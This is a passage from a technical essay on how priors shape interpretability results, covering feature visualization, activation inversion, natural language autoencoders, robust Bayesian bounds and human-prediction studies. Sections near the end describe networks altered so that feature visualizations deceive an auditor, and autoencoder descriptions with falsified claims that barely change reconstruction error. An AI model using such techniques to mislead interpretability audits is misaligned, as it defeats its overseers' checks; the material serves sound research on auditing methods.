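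Kallioinen and colleagues caution against repeatedly adjusting a prior until the warnings disappear. The same applies to feature visualization, where someone could try many regularizers and publish only the one whose pictures barely change.

### Settings that scale a prior

Many interpretability methods already have a setting that works like α or β:

| Setting | Component it scales | Effect of doubling it |
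|---|---|---|
| Regularizer weight λ in activation maximization | Prior | Power of 2 |
| L2 penalty on a probe's weights | Prior | Power of 2 |
| Sparsity penalty λ in a sparse autoencoder | Prior on the strengths | Power of 2 |
| Constant C in Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversions | Likelihood | Power of 2 |
| Guidance strength β in EnergyDPS | Likelihood | Power of 2 |
| KL coefficient β in a natural language autoencoder (NLA) | Likelihood | Power of ½ |

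The last row follows because doubling β changes the likelihood from exp(r/β) to exp(r/(2β)), which is its square root. The table excludes k, the number in a TopK autoencoder, because changing k changes which lists of strengths are allowed rather than making the same prior stronger or weaker.

Changing a setting usually means rerunning the method, and for an autoencoder or a verbalizer it means retraining. Retraining also changes the dictionary or the reconstructor, so these experiments only approximate power-scaling.

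If a method returns only its best output, that output depends only on the relative weight of the prior and the likelihood. Doubling the prior's power therefore has the same effect as halving the likelihood's. The output's sensitivities to the two are equal and opposite, so comparing them cannot distinguish a conflict between the prior and the data from uninformative data.

Worse, a detail that comes entirely from the prior may not change at all when the regularizer weight does. Suppose the two pixels in the earlier inversion were uncorrelated and only the first was measured. The best estimate of the second pixel would be its prior mean, zero, at every weight, and a researcher might mistake this stability for strong evidence. Random samples would reveal the problem, because their spread for the second pixel would narrow as the prior strengthened but would not respond to the likelihood.

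When sampling is impractical, it helps to record the fit at each setting of the prior. If the image changes but fits the activations equally well, the activations aren't evidence for one version over the other.

### What scaling misses

In the original two-pixel example, the pixels have a prior correlation of 0.9 and the measurement of the first pixel is 1. Scaling the prior gives these reconstructions:

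| Power of the prior | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 2 ÷ pixel 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.889 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Both pixels change by the same proportion, so nothing in the table suggests that the second was never measured. Raising a bell-curve prior to the power α divides every variance and covariance by α, and the correlation stays the same. The estimate of the second pixel depends on that correlation, so the researcher has to change the correlation itself:

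| Prior correlation | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

Now the first pixel stays at 0.8 and the second falls to zero. Likewise, in the lawn-mower example, the grass in the picture is 90% as strong as the mower at every regularizer weight.

Power-scaling also has no effect on hard constraints, because zero raised to any positive power is zero, or on uniform priors, because equal probabilities stay equal. MACO's prior fixes the wave magnitudes, which is a hard constraint, and makes all phases equally probable. Its sensitivity to power-scaling is therefore zero, even though it is one of the most restrictive priors in feature visualization.

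As Kallioinen and colleagues acknowledge, low sensitivity only shows that the result withstands the particular change tested. A researcher should therefore also replace parts of the prior, such as the generator, its training data, its architecture or the starting point of the search.

### Four priors for one black hole

Astronomers have tested an image of a black hole by changing the prior used to reconstruct it. The Event Horizon Telescope, a global network of radio telescopes, produced the first picture of a black hole in 2019. Infinitely many images fit its sparse measurements, so any reconstruction needs a prior. Feng, Bouman and Freeman (2024), in *Event-horizon-scale Imaging of M87\*, under Different Assumptions via Deep Generative Image Priors*, trained the same kind of diffusion model on four sets of images and used each trained model as the prior for the same telescope data. The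 sets contained everyday objects, simulations of hot gas around a black hole, a simpler crescent-shaped model of a black hole, and celebrities' faces.

The table shows the results for one day of observations. Diameter and width are in microarcseconds, a unit of angle, and central brightness is relative to the ring.

| Feature | Everyday objects | Gas simulations | Crescent model | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
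| Diameter | 41.2 ± 5.3 | 41.2 ± 2.2 | 42.6 ± 2.3 | 41.7 ± 8.1 |
| Width of the ring | 12.4 ± 3.4 | 9.1 ± 3.5 | 19.7 ± 4.2 | 15.1 ± 6.6 |
| Central brightness | 0.07 ± 0.04 | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.25 ± 0.03 | 0.09 ± 0.07 |

All four priors produced a ring of about the same diameter, including the one trained on faces, where the ring seemed to be made from an eye. The ring's orientation and the unevenness of its brightness were also roughly stable, but its width and central brightness depended heavily on the prior.

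A narrow margin of error can be misleading when only one prior is used. For central brightness, the gas simulations gave 0.02 ± 0.01 and the crescent model gave 0.25 ± 0.03. Each margin is narrow because it is calculated on the assumption that its prior is right. Feng and colleagues found that stronger priors generally produced less uncertainty.

Checking the fit to the data would not have revealed a bad prior either. In a simulation where the true image was two separate blobs, images made with the everyday-objects prior had a correlation of 0.94 with the truth, compared with 0.49 for the gas prior, which strongly favours rings. Yet both fitted part of the simulated telescope data almost equally well, with error scores of 0.96 and 1.00, where about 1 is good.

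Researchers can also change a prior to test one suspected bias. In another simulation, the everyday-objects prior gave a crescent a sharp corner. Feng and colleagues suspected that the many horizontal and vertical lines in photographs of cars, animals and horizons caused this. They trained one new prior on warped versions of the photographs and another on random patterns with no preferred direction, and neither produced the corner.

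The ring still depends on an assumption shared by all four priors, because every training set showed a compact object in the centre of the image. Feng and colleagues suggest that basic properties of natural images may be enough to recover the ring when the field of view is restricted in this way.

### Different generators for the same unit

In feature visualization, researchers mostly make such comparisons by eye. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues show pictures that seven methods made for the same output units of CaffeNet. For "bell pepper", several hand-designed priors scattered pieces of pepper across the image, while the image generator gave a more realistic overall structure. The number of peppers in such a picture is therefore poor evidence about the unit.

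In the paper that introduced DGN-AM, Nguyen and colleagues compared their generator with hand-made priors on CaffeNet's hidden units. The two methods often agreed on what a unit detects, but the generator drew human and animal faces badly, so a researcher who used only the generator could have missed units that respond to faces. The agreement is useful evidence, but the methods were not fully independent, because the hand-made method started its search from averages of real photographs.

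Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, measured the effect of changing the generator in experiments on real neurons. They recorded from macaque visual areas V1, V4 and the posterior inferotemporal cortex (PIT), listed here from earliest to latest. In each session, activity at one recording site guided two image searches at once. One search used DeePSim, the DGN-AM generator, which tends to produce textures without whole objects, and the other used BigGAN, which produces realistic objects. After each round, the search algorithm based new images on those that had evoked the most activity.

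At one site in PIT, DeePSim produced a brown curved surface and BigGAN produced a bird-like creature on grass. Both images excited the site about equally, and the bird's neck had a similar curved edge. The curved edge therefore explains the responses better than the bird does, although the site could also respond to two unrelated things. Someone who saw only the BigGAN image might have called the site a bird detector.

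Over all 154 sessions, the two generators' pictures had an average similarity of 0.414 for the same site and 0.397 for different sites, on a measure based on a neural network's features. The difference is statistically significant but small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, so the overall appearance of these pictures depends much more on the generator than on the site that guided the search. Agreement was clearer on which regions of the pictures predicted a site's activity. Maps of those regions had a median correlation of 0.13 for the same site and 0.004 for different sites.

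The choice of generator also determined whether a search worked at all:

| Visual area | Successful searches with DeePSim | Successful searches with BigGAN |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| PIT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

A researcher who used only BigGAN might have concluded that the V1 sites had no clear preference. In the same comparison on artificial networks, DeePSim did better in every layer, including the final object-classification layer. Wang and Ponce recommend using several generators, but they note that theirs differ in architecture, training and internal features, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the differences in results.

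### Pictures with almost no prior

Activation maximization works without a regularizer on robust networks, which are trained to resist small changes to their inputs. This leaves the starting image as the main remaining choice. Engstrom and colleagues varied it, using random noise, ordinary photographs and images unlike the training data. For a robust network, the picture produced for each unit showed the same concept from every starting image, and that concept also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most. For a standard network, the result often resembled the starting image.

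Inversion showed the same contrast. With the robust network, searching for an image whose activations matched those of a target photograph produced an image resembling the target, whatever image the search started from.

These results make it unlikely that the concepts in the robust network's pictures came from the starting image, but the results don't transfer to a standard network.

In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) used the same generator to make images for both kinds of network. The standard network's images lacked the usual fine noise, and the paper attributes its absence to the generator. If the noise mattered to the network, these images would not show it.

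Twenty-five people also sorted the images into 12 categories. They recognised the images that most strongly activated the robust network about as accurately as photographs, but were much less accurate with the standard network's images. Since the generator was the same, this difference probably comes from the networks. But a generator can suit one network better than another, as DGN-AM's generator suited CaffeNet.

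*Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* (2021) varied both the network and the inverter. It inverted activations from a standard and a robust version of AlexNet, using generators trained on three different objectives. The first rewarded only matching pixels, the second also rewarded matching features, and the third added a realism score from another network. When the objective combined pixels and features, the robust activations gave clearly better reconstructions than the standard ones. This design lets researchers compare two networks under the same prior and two priors on the same network. If the networks differ under only one prior, the difference depends on both the network and the prior.

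### Rewriting a verbalizer's warm start

Changing an NLA's KL coefficient alters how closely the verbalizer stays to its warm start, but it doesn't change the summaries the verbalizer first learned to imitate. Testing the influence of those summaries requires rewriting them.

Zhang and Turner (2026) ran the fullest experiment of this kind. They trained several NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, and changed only the instructions to Claude, which wrote the summaries. In one version, every summary ended with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed, a line associated with the Roman senator Cato. Qwen almost certainly doesn't hold this opinion, so any mention of it in the NLA's output would have to come from the summaries.

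The verbalizer learned to add the sentence to every description, but fewer than 100 rounds of reinforcement learning removed it completely. Zhang and Turner then had Claude write a love of Carthage into the summaries so that it was harder to separate from the content. Mentions of Carthage fell to 9% of descriptions after 100 rounds and 0.6% after 200. When training ended after 780 rounds, 2 of 1,000 descriptions mentioned Carthage, and neither expressed affection for it.

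It makes sense that training removed these remarks, because descriptions could contain at most 150 tokens and a remark that is the same for every activation uses up space without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart.

The false summaries described earlier had a more lasting effect, as a comparison before and after reinforcement learning shows:

| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
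|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

A plausible claim here is one that a judge model rated as true of the text. Reinforcement learning almost closed the gap in reconstruction but not in accuracy, and it made the ordinary NLA less accurate.

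Varying only the KL coefficient of the ordinary NLA would not have shown that false descriptions could work almost as well.

Zhang and Turner offer two explanations, which could both be true. First, the few true details, such as the last word of the text, may be enough for a decent reconstruction. An NLA trained only on the final paragraphs of the summaries, which describe the end of the text, still explained 0.67 of the variance. Second, the falsehoods may follow a pattern. If Claude tends to invent similar things about similar texts, the reconstructor can learn to work backwards from the inventions.

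Together, the experiments suggest that training removes habits that waste space but can keep false statements that vary with the activation. The results come from one fairly small model and 20,000 documents, while Anthropic's configuration used 100,000. Larger systems may be more accurate. With Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 24% of claims about details. That NLA explained 0.61 of the variance, less than either of Zhang and Turner's systems.

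### Measuring the difference

Two outputs can be close by one measure and far apart by another, so the distance measure should suit the claim being tested. For a claim about a unit's preferred colour, a researcher could compare average colours. Pixel-by-pixel distance works poorly for deciding whether a picture contains a dog, because moving the dog slightly changes most of the pixels. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem in their simulations by shifting each reconstruction to its best match with the true image before scoring it. For complex models, Kallioinen and colleagues recommend measuring the quantities the researcher cares about instead of every parameter.

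The easiest measure for descriptions is often a count of how many make a particular claim. A general text-similarity score may mostly measure style, so two paragraphs in the same format can score as similar even if one is about dogs and the other about wolves.

The next step is to measure how much the output changes when the prior stays the same. Wang and Ponce (for their artificial units) and Tausani and colleagues each ran ten searches per unit from different random seeds. The typical distance between such runs is the noise floor, and a new prior has a detectable effect only if it moves the output further than that. Kallioinen and colleagues similarly mark two standard errors on their plots to help readers judge whether a change is meaningful.

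Suppose a verbalizer mentions a dog in 60 of 100 descriptions under one prior and 48 of 100 under another. The difference is 12 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 100) = 0.07

or 7 points. The change is less than two standard errors, so it could be chance. With 400 descriptions under each prior, the standard error would be 3.5 points and the same difference would be hard to dismiss.

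Repeated descriptions from one verbalizer don't show how much descriptions vary between training runs. If changing the prior requires retraining, the researcher should train several verbalizers with the old prior and several with the new one.

A comparison with unrelated units is also useful. Without the score for different sites, readers might have taken Wang and Ponce's similarity of 0.414 for moderate agreement.

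Reporting the results detail by detail is more informative than giving a single robustness score. For the PIT site, a useful report would include that a curved edge appeared with both generators, while the bird and the grass appeared only with BigGAN. It should also name the priors, since the edge has been shown to be stable only across those Wang and Ponce tried.

### Choosing priors that disagree

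Similar priors can produce similar results even when the agreement doesn't come from the target model. In the two-pixel example, prior correlations of 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95 give estimates of 0.68, 0.72 and 0.76 for the second pixel. These estimates look stable, but a prior correlation of zero would have given an estimate of zero.

Feng and colleagues ran a similar comparison on simulated data. They trained one prior on all of their gas simulations and one on each half. The three priors usually gave ring features, including width, that agreed within their margins of error. This shows that the training was repeatable, but the width still changed substantially with other kinds of prior.

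Clinical trials offer a way to choose contrasting priors. Penn describes a common practice of analysing a trial under both a sceptical prior, which assumes the treatment has no benefit, and an enthusiastic one, which assumes it works. For the claim that a unit responds to grass, a sceptical prior would be a generator that can draw grass but rarely does. If that generator still draws grass for this unit but not for others, the claim has much stronger support than if ten generators trained on photographs of lawns had all drawn it.

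## Bounding the answer over a whole class of priors

A sceptical prior and an enthusiastic one give two answers, but another reasonable prior might give a third. Robust Bayesian analysis starts with a set of acceptable priors, applies Bayes' rule to each one and reports the range of conclusions. In *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, Berger (1994) describes the subject as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs.

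The set usually contains infinitely many priors, but we can often calculate the lowest and highest probability of a claim without trying them all. Statisticians call these the lower and upper posterior probabilities. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics*, interpret the lower probability as a guarantee, because the claim is at least that probable under every prior in the set.

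### Contaminating a prior

A common choice is the contamination class. It starts from a base prior that the researcher mostly trusts, and lets a fraction ε of the probability go anywhere:

prior = (1 − ε) × base prior + ε × anything

In the earlier dog-and-wolf example, the base prior is 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "wolf". If the likelihoods are 0.2 for "dog" and 0.1 for "wolf", the posterior probability of "dog" is 0.18/0.19, or about 0.947.

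To find the lowest probability of "dog" when ε = 0.1, we give the whole free tenth to "wolf". The prior for "dog" falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the prior for "wolf" rises to 0.19:

(0.81 × 0.2) / (0.81 × 0.2 + 0.19 × 0.1) = 0.895

Giving the free tenth to "dog" instead raises its prior to 0.91 and its posterior to 0.953. No other prior in the class gives a posterior outside these limits, because the posterior for "dog" rises with its prior.

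| ε | Lowest probability of "dog" | Highest probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| 0.1 | 0.895 | 0.953 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The lowest probability reaches 0.5 at ε = 0.63, so a researcher would have to distrust almost two thirds of the base prior before "wolf" could become the more probable reading.

With more than two possible outputs, the lowest probability of a claim is

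(1 − ε) × m × p / [(1 − ε) × m + ε × L]

Here p is the claim's posterior probability under the base prior, m is the average likelihood under the base prior (0.19 in the example), and L is the highest likelihood of any output for which the claim is false. The formula puts all the free probability on that output, which increases the denominator as much as possible without adding anything to the numerator. To get the claim's highest probability, we instead put the free probability on the best-fitting output for which the claim is true, which adds ε times that output's likelihood to both the numerator and the denominator. Giacomini and colleagues trace this result to Huber (1973).

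L can come from an output to which the base prior assigns zero probability. Suppose a third reading, "coyote", has a base prior of zero and a likelihood of 0.8. With ε = 0.1, the lowest probability of "dog" drops from 0.895 to 0.645. Power-scaling would not reveal this, because it leaves a prior probability of zero unchanged.

Some contaminations are too implausible to take seriously, so statisticians often restrict them. Berger and Berliner (1986) studied both unrestricted contaminations and symmetric ones with a single peak, and Sivaganesan and Berger (1989) calculated ranges for single-peaked contaminations. For the dog and the wolf, a similar restriction would prevent the contamination from favouring wolves over dogs. With ε = 0.5, this raises the lowest probability of "dog" from 0.62 to 0.82.

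Another option is to include every prior within a certain KL divergence of the base prior. This class keeps the base prior's hard constraints. If the base prior gives "coyote" zero probability, so does every prior in the class, because a prior that gave it any probability would be infinitely far from the base prior.

### What more data cannot settle

In the two-pixel inversion, suppose the researcher is confident that each pixel has mean 0 and variance 1 but is unsure how the pixels are correlated. The class then contains a prior for every correlation r from −0.9 to 0.9. For a measurement of 1, the estimate of pixel 1 is 0.8 under every prior in the class. The estimate of pixel 2 is 0.8 × r, which ranges from −0.72 to 0.72.

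Measuring the first pixel again does not help. If n measurements average 1, the noise variance falls to 0.25/n, and both estimates change:

| Measurements of pixel 1 | Estimate of pixel 1 | Range for pixel 2 | Variance of pixel 2 if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.72 to 0.72 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.998 | −0.898 to 0.898 | 0.192 |
| Unlimited | 1 | −0.9 to 0.9 | 0.19 |

The range for pixel 2 widens as the data accumulate, because each prior applies its correlation to a more certain value of pixel 1. Someone who used only the prior with r = 0.9 would see the uncertainty shrink and might conclude that the measurements were determining pixel 2.

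Economists call this partial identification. The data narrow a quantity down to a set of values, called the identified set, but cannot favour one value in the set over another. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) explains that once we know everything the data can determine, the prior for the rest stays the same. In the example, the measurements can revise the distribution of pixel 1, but not the distribution of pixel 2 for a given value of pixel 1.

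Poirier (1998) writes in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* that there is no "Bayesian free lunch". A proper prior always produces a posterior, but in a nonidentified model some quantities have the same distribution before and after the data. One such quantity here is pixel 2 minus r times pixel 1. If r = 0.9, its variance stays at 0.19 however many measurements we take.

The distribution of pixel 2 itself does change when the data arrive. Giacomini and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the prior with the posterior to judge what the data identified. Sensitivity to the choice of prior is a better guide.

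Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, turn this into a method. They keep a single prior for the part that data can revise and allow every possible prior for the part that data cannot. The calculation has three steps:

1. Draw many values of whatever the data can determine from its posterior.
2. For each draw, find all the answers that are compatible with it.
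3. Count the draws for which the claim is true of every compatible answer. Their share is the lower probability. The share for which it is true of at least one compatible answer is the upper probability.

The toy unit adds two pixels whose brightness cannot be negative. Suppose we recorded its activation imprecisely and know only that the sum is above 5 and has a 60% chance of being at least 10. The claim that at least one pixel has a brightness of 5 or more then has a lower probability of 60% and an upper probability of 100%. Every pair that sums to at least 10 satisfies the claim, but smaller sums leave it open. If the sum is 8, for example, (8, 0) satisfies it and (4, 4) does not. For the claim that the *first* pixel is at least 5, the range is 0 to 100%, because either pixel could account for the whole sum.

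Economists have found that the part of the prior that data cannot revise often matters a great deal. Giacomini and Kitagawa estimated how an economy responds to monetary policy and calculated intervals that contain at least 90% of the probability under every prior in their class. All of these intervals included zero. Assumptions about the signs of the effects narrowed the range only a little, but adding stronger assumptions narrowed it more. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) notes that in some applications of this kind, much of the apparent information in the standard posterior came from the prior.

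### What a unit's best image leaves open

In the inversion examples, the researcher knows the network and is uncertain about the input, whereas someone reading a feature visualization has the picture and is uncertain how the unit responds to other inputs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked what the picture guarantees about those responses. Their result is a limiting case of robust analysis, in which the class contains every unit that would have produced the same picture.

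They treat a unit as a function whose inputs and output are numbers between 0 and 1. The reader sees the images with the highest and lowest responses, along with the values of those responses, and can use any rule to predict the response to other images. Always guessing the midpoint between the two values, for example, is never wrong by more than half the difference between them.

The main theorem is that no rule can guarantee anything better. For any rule and any unit, there is a unit with the same two images and the same two responses for which the rule's largest error is at least half that distance.

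The proof needs only two functions of a single input. Both have their lowest response, 0, at an input of 0.2 and their highest, 1, at an input of 0.8:

- The first stays at 0 until the input reaches 0.5, climbs steadily to 1 at 0.8, and stays there.
- The second stays at 0 until 0.2, climbs steadily to 1 at 0.5, and stays there.

For an input of 0.5, the first function gives 0 and the second gives 1. The reader has the same information about both, so the rule makes the same prediction for both and must be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. A small neural network can compute either function exactly. (Each function also reaches its extremes at other inputs. Giving the flat parts a slight slope would remove these ties and barely change the error.)

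Knowing that a function is convex, or shaped like a bowl, does not guarantee that a reader can predict it accurately. Suppose one function returns its input unchanged, while another stays at 0 until the input reaches 0.5 and then climbs steadily to 1. Both are convex, with their lowest response at input 0 and their highest at input 1. At 0.5 they differ by half the range, so any prediction is wrong by at least a quarter of the range for one of them. At 0.7 they give 0.7 and 0.4, so a reader who knows only what the two functions share cannot tell whether the response is nearer the top or the bottom.

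In the table, "no" means that the reader has no guarantee, not that every prediction will fail.

| What the reader knows about the unit | Can they predict its response? | Can they tell if it is nearer the highest or the lowest? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network that minimizes the average error on some data | No | No |
| Its response has a known maximum steepness | No | Only if the maximum is low |
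| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
| It never falls as an input number rises | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs, plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one input, plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The image a unit responds to most doesn't show how much the unit depends on each pixel. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of two pixels and responds most to (1, 0) and least to (0, 1). The first pixel's weight must be positive and the second's negative, but either could be much larger in magnitude. The response to (1, 1) would be near the maximum if the first weight were much larger, and near the minimum if the second were.

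Surprisingly, a regularizer can help here. With a bell-curve prior, the picture of a linear unit was x = m + kSw. A reader who knows the prior and k can reverse the formula:

w = S⁻¹(x − m) / k

For the earlier picture (10, 1), this recovers the unit's weights, (0.1, 1), whereas the strict maximum would have shown only their signs. A stated prior can therefore make a picture more informative if the reader can undo its effect. For a nonlinear unit, a single picture is not enough to do this.

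Showing the reader more images does not remove the problem. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two simple functions can have the same top five or ten images and still behave very differently elsewhere.

### Experiments on older classifiers

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that real networks can behave this way. Their experiments first appeared in 2023 and used image classifiers from the mid-2010s, so they provide little evidence about current models.

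In one experiment, researchers altered a layer of ResNet-50 so that all 512 of its units had nearly identical feature visualizations. They added a second filter to each unit, with a threshold high enough to keep the filter inactive on every photograph. Activation maximization pushes a unit's response well beyond the level that photographs produce, which activates the added filter and lets it determine the visualization. The network's accuracy on photographs didn't change.

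Another alteration added a detector to Inception-V1 that distinguished photographs from the images that arise during activation maximization, and switched each output unit's behaviour accordingly. The units responded normally to photographs, but a unit's visualization could be another unit's picture or even the Mona Lisa. Accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A company could therefore prepare a network in advance to deceive an auditor who relied on feature visualizations.

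The other experiment tested an unaltered Inception-V1. If a visualization for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in each layer as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues measured the correlation between the two sets of activations in every layer, on a scale where 1 is the typical similarity of two photographs from the same class and 0 that of two from different classes. The visualizations scored close to 0 in the first two thirds of the network, and the score rose only in the last third.

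This is good evidence that the pictures and photographs produced the same output through different paths in the model. A visualization that passes the test could still be misleading. A stronger image prior would probably raise the score by making the picture more like a photograph, and an actual photograph of a cat would pass easily, but neither would show that the reader had learned what the unit responds to.

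### Are real units this unpredictable?

Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are very simple functions that training could easily produce. They are responding to the objection that the theorem considers the worst case, while training produces much more regular functions. They leave open how often training produces such counterexamples, because answering that would require a detailed understanding of which functions training tends to find.

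People do make useful predictions from feature visualizations. In experiments that Geirhos and colleagues discuss, participants studied a unit's visualizations and then chose which of two photographs would activate it more strongly. They did better than chance, but the choice was easier because one photograph in each pair activated the unit extremely strongly and the other extremely weakly.

Geirhos and colleagues argue that for every unit a person predicts correctly, there is another with the same visualization that the person would get wrong. This is true, but it doesn't tell us much if the second unit almost never occurs in trained networks. That is a reasonable defence of feature visualization in practice, but it means the reader's confidence comes partly from a prior about trained networks, which only tests on real units can support.

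We can make "regular" precise by limiting how steeply the response can change. In the first pair of functions, suppose the response can change by at most 2 per unit of input. Then the response at 0.5 is at most 0.6 above the lowest point and at most 0.6 below the highest, so it lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If the limit is 4, the response at 0.5 could be anything from 0 to 1. In Ilyas and colleagues' experiment, changes too slight to notice moved photographs into other classes, which suggests that the limit for an ordinary classifier is high, at least in some directions.

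### Who chooses the class?

If a class of priors is too wide, the bounds are uninformative. Engstrom and colleagues' altered photograph showed that very different images can have nearly the same activations. If the class allows every possible image, the probability of almost any claim about what an ordinary classifier's input looked like can therefore range from nearly 0 to nearly 1. Restricting the class to realistic photographs would narrow the range, but the researcher would then have to justify the restriction, because much of the result would come from it.

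A class that is too narrow makes the answer look less sensitive to the prior than it is. With ε = 0.01, the probability of "dog" ranges only from 0.942 to 0.948, but an even prior would give 0.667. Kallioinen and colleagues suggest that slightly power-scaled priors are a reasonable class because they represent similar assumptions to the original prior. But these priors also keep any errors in the original, such as a wrong correlation between two pixels.

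Giacomini and Kitagawa's method leaves less to the researcher's discretion, because the class includes every prior for whatever the data cannot revise. But someone still has to decide which images or descriptions are possible. A narrow class helps the person making a claim and a wide one helps a critic, so it would help to choose the class before calculating the range. With a contamination class, the researcher can also publish the value of ε at which the conclusion could change (0.63 for the dog) and let readers decide whether that much doubt is reasonable. Giacomini and Kitagawa recommend reporting the standard result alongside the robust one, and comparing the two shows how much the single prior added.

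### Using these ranges in interpretability

Geirhos and colleagues developed their theorem and experiments specifically for feature visualization. The contamination bounds, the KL classes and Giacomini and Kitagawa's method come from statistics and econometrics, and applying them to pictures or descriptions of a network's internals is a proposal. The dog and two-pixel calculations illustrate how this could work but are not results about real networks.

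The main practical difficulty is finding the best-fitting alternative. If inverting activations produces a photograph with grass, a researcher could search for realistic images without grass whose activations match the recorded ones equally well. If a verbalizer reports a dog, the researcher would look for the description without a dog that gives the lowest reconstruction error, which determines L in the contamination formula. Good alternatives may be common, since NLAs trained on ordinary summaries and NLAs trained on false ones reconstructed activations almost equally well, although their reconstructors were trained separately.

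These ranges also assume that the likelihood is correct. An NLA's likelihood depends on a reconstructor trained alongside the verbalizer, so varying only the prior would understate the uncertainty. Robust Bayesian analysis can also use a set of likelihoods, for example one obtained by retraining the reconstructor several times.

If the researcher finds a realistic image without grass that matches the activations, the activations did not require grass. If the search finds no such image, either the activations require grass or the search missed an image that exists. Any range calculated from such a search could therefore be narrower than the true one.

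## Testing the details against evidence the prior did not supply

A researcher can check a single claim in the output against evidence the method never used, such as the unit's response to a new photograph or the target model's next answer. This does not require finding a rival output that fits equally well. The check is needed even when the fit is good, because the fit is a score for the whole output and one false detail may barely change it.

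*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* gives figures for one NLA, which describes activations from Qwen2.5-7B. The activations that it rebuilt from its descriptions pointed about 22 degrees away from the true ones. Changing one word of a description moved the rebuilt activation by 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. For an exact right angle, Pythagoras' theorem gives a new error of about

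√(22² + 1.6²) = 22.06

The change therefore adds only 0.06 degrees to the error, the same as the average the paper measured for descriptions with one falsified claim. Substituting the description from another conversation added almost 24 degrees.

### Can people predict what a unit responds to?

A feature visualization implies a prediction that photographs sharing its contents will activate the unit. The main studies of whether people can make such predictions date from 2020 to 2023 and used image classifiers that are now old. Their accuracy figures are of historical interest, but researchers can still use their experimental designs to test any picture of a unit.

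*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well people could predict what activates a channel in Inception V1. A channel is a group of units that respond to the same pattern at different positions. Participants studied images that activated a channel most and least, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. They were right 82% of the time after studying feature visualizations, 92% after studying photographs, and close to the chance level of 50% without any images to study.

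Only ten people took part, but a second experiment with 23 people gave the same ranking. Participants also scored higher with photographs when they saw just one image (73% to 65%), and experts did no better than lay people.

People clearly learned something true about the channels from the visualizations. The photographs may have done better partly because the test images were also photographs, so the test gave visualizations no credit for showing patterns that photographs lack. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the visualizations also did worse because they take a different path from photographs through most of the network.

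When a photograph of a mower on a lawn excites a unit, a reader can't tell whether the unit is responding to the mower or the grass. Feature visualizations were supposed to fix this. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether they do. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different area. One patch reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more.

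| What participants studied first | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Feature visualizations | 67% |
| Photographs | 67% |
| A mixture of both | 67% |
| Photographs blurred except for one important patch | 66% |
| Nothing | 60% |

The visualizations helped a little, but no more than photographs did. A person who ignored the unit and always chose the copy with the main object uncovered would have scored 63%. The task was difficult partly because the patches had a fixed size and could not always cover exactly the part that mattered.

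In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the earlier task without patches on 767 units from nine classifiers. Participants were more accurate with photographs than with visualizations for every classifier tested with both, including one robust network. The test photographs were the most extreme in the collection. When the researchers used slightly less extreme ones for two of the networks, accuracy fell sharply with photographs and almost to chance with visualizations. Someone who has seen what activates a unit most may therefore know little about its ordinary behaviour.

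Two later works used the patch task to evaluate newer methods. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* recruited 191 people for a version of it. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that, among 174 participants, both the visualization method and the network affected how often people chose correctly. The comparison included people who saw no visualization, so this result alone doesn't show that one method worked better than another.

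Asking people to rate pictures is a weaker test than the patch task, in which the network determines the right answer and the choice of image prior cannot change it. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) introduced a method that makes a picture's activations resemble those of real photographs. For units inside the network, participants rated how closely the pictures resembled natural images. Like the realism scores discussed earlier, these ratings partly reflect the prior.

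A researcher can also run the patch test without participants. To test whether the lawn-mower unit responds to grass, they can cover the grass in photographs of mowers, measure how far the activation falls, and compare that drop with the effect of covering an equal area of pavement or sky.

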